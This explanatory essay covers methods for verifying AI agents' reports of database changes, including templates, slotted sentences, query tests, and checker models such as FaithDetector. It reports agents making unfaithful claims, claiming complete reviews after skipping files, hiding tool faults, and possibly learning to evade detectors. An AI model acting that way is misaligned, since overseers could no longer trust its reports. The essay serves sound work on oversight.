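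If a program can test a sentence, it can also catch this kind of padding by removing one cited row at a time from the diff and rerunning the test. "Three support tickets are closed" fails if any of its three rows is removed, so all three are necessary. "The agent updated the shop's records" still passes whichever row is removed, so it doesn't explain any of them.

### Which claims have a test?

A program can check soundness only where somebody has defined what would make the claim true:

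| Claim | What a program could check |
|---|---|
| "A refund of $48.20 on order 7741 is pending." | The diff has a new refund row with this order number, 4820 in the column of cents, and the state "pending" |
| "The rest of order 7741 is unchanged." | No other changed value, in any table that concerns orders, belongs to this order |
| "The customer's complaint is resolved." | Nothing, until the shop defines "resolved" |
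| "The supplier's liability is now uncapped." | Nothing, because a lawyer has to read the contract |

The shop could define "resolved" as a closed ticket plus a refund that the provider has confirmed. That would make the claim testable, but the claim would mean only that those two things had happened, so it would be true even if the customer were still furious. Readers who don't know the definition will take "resolved" in its ordinary sense.

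How often a claim needs checking depends on how much of the sentence the model writes, and designers have tried several ways to divide the writing.

### Templates and written rules

A program can fill a fixed template, such as "Refund of {amount} recorded on order {order}", with values from the records. The model writes nothing, so it can't change the amount or order number, or claim that an apology was sent when none was.

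The condition that selects the template can still be wrong; for example, a rule meant for refunds might match a chargeback. Template text also tends to be formulaic, as Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*.

Somebody has to write the conditions, and a language model could take over that part. In *An End-to-End Framework for Functionality-Embedded Provenance Graph Construction and Threat Interpretation* (Ghosh, Klair and colleagues, 2026), a system called Auto-Prov does this for the rules that turn system logs into provenance graphs:

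1. It groups log lines by format and picks a few examples of each.
2. A large model, GPT-4o, extracts from each example who acted, on what, how and when. It extracts the direction of the action seven times, and the majority decides.
3. A smaller model, LLaMA 3, writes a search pattern for each extracted value that finds the same value in the raw line.
4. Ordinary code applies the patterns to all the other lines.

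After the third step, no model reads the logs, so none can invent a value, and the same line always gives the same result. But a bad pattern repeats its mistake on every line it matches. In the database's log, the line for the kettle refund starts with the row's number, 5512, and the amount, 4820, comes later. A pattern that picks the first number would report a plausible refund of $55.12 instead of $48.20. The counting test would still pass, because the pattern matched the row. A person who compares a few results with the raw lines would find the mistake quickly.

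The published results give little evidence of how often the patterns are right. Ghosh and colleagues measured how well existing attack detectors worked with the new graphs. Their score is the chance that a detector ranks an item from an attack above a harmless one, and it rose by 0.23 on average in one collection of logs and by 0.15 in another. But Auto-Prov also labels each program or file with its purpose, and these labels accounted for much of the improvement. For one attack, the new graphs alone raised a detector's score from 0.47 to 0.53, and adding the labels raised it to 0.96.

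Among the other models tested in the third step, one occasionally wrote no pattern for certain web requests in the Firefox logs, and another wrote no usable patterns. These failures are relatively easy to notice because counting the unmatched lines would reveal them.

### Sentences with slots

A model can also write the sentence and leave the values to a program, as in SymGen, a method by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues. The model might write "The shop has requested a refund of {{refund.amount}}", and a program inserts the amount. A reader who points at the amount sees which field it came from.

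Finding the right field afterwards would be much harder, because the same value often appears in several places. A search for 4820 in the refund's records finds the refund row and both ledger rows. In a test on 20 basketball summaries, a simple text search found the right field for 35% of values in one model's summaries and 46% in the other's. The models' own references were right more than 99.5% of the time.

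Slots should help most when a value is surprising. If the refund row contained 482000, the program would insert $4,820.00 even if the model expected $48.20. But slots made little difference when the researchers had GPT-3.5 write obituaries of famous scientists, some with altered facts, and tested whether the text contained the right answers to questions about them. Without examples in the prompt, texts with slots scored 71.8% and ordinary prose 69.1%. With two examples, the scores were 78.6% and 79.3%, perhaps because the texts with slots left out a little more.

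A slot protects only the value inside it, so the sentence around it can still be false. For example, "The customer has received {{refund.amount}}" refers to the right field but is false while the refund is pending. The model can also type a figure without using a slot, or refer to a field that doesn't exist. In the worst case, 4% of the texts had at least one reference that the program could not fill. These results are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

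### Statements that become queries

Checking the words around the value requires testing the whole statement. For example, "Every refund made this morning is pending" can be checked with a query that counts this morning's refunds in any state other than pending. The statement holds if the count is zero.

Eida and colleagues tried this with four open-weight models and 100 artificial tables of 15 rows each. A model wrote 20 statements about a table, for example that most people over 70 are self-employed or retired. The same model then wrote a short Python program to test each statement. For this step it received the column names and the statements but not the values, so it couldn't fit the test to the answer. The programs confirmed 48.7% of the smallest model's statements and 93.8% of the largest model's.

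People then judged the statements for a sample of tables and agreed with the programs 91.2% of the time. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | People judged it true | People judged it false |
|---|---|---|
| Program confirmed the statement | 1,751 | 39 |
| Program rejected the statement | 172 | 438 |

About 2% of the confirmed statements were false, while 28% of the rejected ones were true. For a manager, this is better than the reverse because she can rely on most of what passes, though somebody has to look at the many correct sentences that the programs rejected. Some programs treated "most" as "all", and others rejected an "X or Y" statement when only one half was true. The largest model did much better than the overall figures, agreeing with people on 97.5% of its statements.

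The same model writes the statement and its test, so one misunderstanding can affect both. Small, clean tables may not reveal this weakness. If the model mistakes the column of cents for dollars, it will write "a refund of $4,820" and a test that looks for 4820, and the test will pass. The shop could reduce this risk by requiring every test to read amounts with a function the shop supplies.

### Prose with citations

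The least restrictive design lets the model write free text and cite records for each sentence. A program can confirm that the cited rows exist, which rules out invented references, but it can't confirm that the sentence follows from them. Wang and colleagues call a connection a candidate link, rather than established support, when the record shows only that content passed from a source to a claim. For example, "The customer has received $48.20", with a citation to the pending refund row, has only a candidate link.

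The links can also be wrong. In *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), GPT-4 summarised patients' medical notes and linked phrases in the summary to passages in the note. Medical experts found 129 of 159 links completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong.

In its last step, Auto-Prov describes detected attacks in free prose. Its model assigns events to stages of an attack and gives reasons. Three other models judged the reasons and accepted more than 80% of them for most attacks. But the judges received only the reasons and the standard definition of each stage, not the records, so a well-argued account of an event that never happened would have passed.

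### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in more than a third of coding agents' reports. They also built FaithDetector, a program that uses the model GPT-6 Astra to check such reports. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with what came before in the record, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. Its instructions draw on the types of error the researchers had found in other reports.

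FaithDetector checks a report against the conversation before it, along with the agent's tool calls and their results. This is weaker evidence than a database's change records, because it includes the agent's own messages and shows only what the tools returned about the outside world.

The researchers compared FaithDetector with the same model given the same material and a single question, whether it could find any unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, about 13 percentage points above the plain question. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for faithful claims and one for unfaithful ones. Four-fifths of the claims were faithful, and both methods found those easier to recognise, so the results for unfaithful claims are more informative. The counts here follow from the published percentages:

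| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | About 420 of 483 (87%) | About 288 of 483 (60%) |
| Unfaithful claims missed | About 63 | About 195 |
| False alarms | About 42 | About 78 |

The comparison doesn't show whether the list of error types caused the difference in results, because FaithDetector also had to judge claims one at a time in a fixed format, which the plain question didn't require.

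In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. Asking the plain question did not reveal this discrepancy, but FaithDetector detected it. One of FaithDetector's false alarms was over a claim that `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`. The record showed that the file was missing beforehand and the command succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. A state diff would have settled the matter by listing the new file.

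These rates may not carry over to a describing model that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose that 2% of its claims are wrong, and that FaithDetector flags the same share of wrong claims and the same share of right ones as before. Out of 1,000 claims, it would flag about 17 of the 20 wrong ones and about 22 of the 980 right ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. Checking would still be worthwhile, because a description with 30 independent claims would contain an undetected error about 7.5% of the time, compared with 45% without the check.

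The researchers left out claims that the record could neither confirm nor refute, which are probably the hardest for a manager to judge too. FaithDetector also checks only what a report contains, so it would have passed all three sentences about the 14 rows without flagging that they left out the supplier's bank account.

### When the checker is a model

A checking model can make mistakes, and some will be the same ones the writer made. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share errors with FaithDetector. They also warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

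A checker may also claim to have checked more than it did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. In another study it cites, agents working with faulty tools reported the problem 91% of the time when a tool returned an outright error, but only 59% of the time when it returned a believable wrong value. The checker's work therefore needs checking too, which ordinary code can do by logging the records the checker opened and comparing them with those the description cites.

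In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) restrict what the checking models can decide. One model, which cannot see the agent's account of what it did, turns the task into a list of conditions. For "refund only the kettle", the conditions might be that order 7741 has one new refund, for the price of the kettle, and that no other refund was issued. Other models propose a test for each condition, run it and review the result. Ordinary code then computes the verdict, and a test that could not run never counts as a pass. The system saves the evidence so that somebody else can repeat the test.

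They tried this on 36 programming tasks that each had both successful and failed recorded attempts. Their system ranked a successful attempt first on 30 tasks. The same underlying model, scoring written records of the attempts, did so on 24. Ties for first place counted, which probably helps a system that sorts attempts into a few verdicts more than one that gives fine-grained scores.

Two of the six failures came from circular conditions, which referred to things the agent itself had changed. In the shop example, this would mean checking the refund against a price list the agent had already edited. In two other cases, the system rejected the only successful attempt because it applied one requirement too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the necessary tests. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that choosing conditions and reviewing evidence still depend on models. Tasks also took about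 ten times as long when they attached the checking to a working agent.

The main advantage of this approach is that a person can sometimes verify the result without trusting any model. For example, one tested program had passed its benchmark's official tests, but the system found an input for which the program gave a wrong answer. Anyone can confirm the error by running the program on that input.

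A checker's accuracy also depends on how much of the record it receives. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, took agent runs that models had judged correctly and replaced groups of low-level operations with a single higher-level action. The models then reached a wrong verdict, or none at all, in 31% of the cases they had previously judged correctly. Across this and two other ways of hiding detail, restoring the original records recovered 85.5% of the lost correct judgments, more than asking again without restoring them. This is a reason for the shop to give the checker the changed rows, not just a summary.

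### Errors that pass both tests

A description can be sound and complete but still mislead. Suppose the shop defines "pending" as "the provider has not confirmed the refund", and its programmers later use the same word for refunds awaiting a manager's approval. The sentence "The provider has not confirmed the refund" is true and passes every test, but the manager who reads it will wait for a provider that never received a request. A checker that uses the same definition can't detect this problem, but the provider's own list of refunds could reveal it.

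The count includes only changes in systems that keep records. If the agent promises the customer a free replacement kettle in a chat that the shop doesn't log, coverage stays at 14 out of 14. It is more honest to report the figure with its limits, for example "all 14 changed rows in the shop's database; customer chats not recorded".

A true description can still give an unhelpful level of detail. "The agent changed 14 rows in the shop's database" follows from the records, covers all of them, would be false if any row were missing, and passes the test for padding. The shop can set a minimum level of detail by listing changes that always need their own sentence, such as new bank details, price changes and deletions. Someone who knows what the readers need has to write that list.

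### Opening a sentence onto its records

Readers can do some of the checking themselves if each effect opens onto the records beneath it. For the agent's three jobs, the manager might get this, with two entries open:

```
[+] A refund of $48.20 on order 7741 is pending.    4 rows
[+] A refund of $31.50 on order 7752 is pending.    4 rows
[-] Three support tickets are closed.               3 rows
      tickets 2201     status: open -> closed
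      tickets 2207     status: open -> closed
      tickets 2213     status: open -> closed
[-] Unexplained                                     3 rows
      suppliers 52     bank_account: ...4471 -> ...9026
      accounts 3       last_login: 09:02 -> 11:47
      counters 1       open_tickets: 38 -> 35
```

Yang and colleagues suggest something similar for agents' reports. In one of their cases, an agent announced "All clean" after a code checker printed that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent had filtered out the rest of the output, and a later check found a formatting error. If the printed line had appeared next to the claim, a reader could have noticed that the line showed only that the run had finished and didn't rule out errors. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether such reports change readers' decisions.

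The best evidence on how readers check summaries comes from medical notes. Kambhamettu and colleagues gave 21 people summaries alongside the original notes. For half the questions, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. When a question concerned something the summary had got wrong, readers answered correctly 12.5% of the time without these links and 70% of the time with them. They also answered faster with the links. With summaries that experts had corrected, the rise from 75% to 90% was too small to rule out chance. In a smaller test of the same idea, the field references in SymGen cut the time people needed to verify a text by 20% on average.

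The jump to 70% probably overstates what the manager would gain. Each question directed readers to the part of the summary with the mistake, but she would have to decide which sentence to open. A typical note was also only about 300 words of English. Ledger rows are harder to read, so the layer she opens should explain each field next to its value.

In the medical study, readers had to hold down a key to see which passages the summary covered. This kept the page uncluttered. But the manager needs to see the unexplained rows from the start, because no sentence in her description would prompt her to look for the supplier's new account number.
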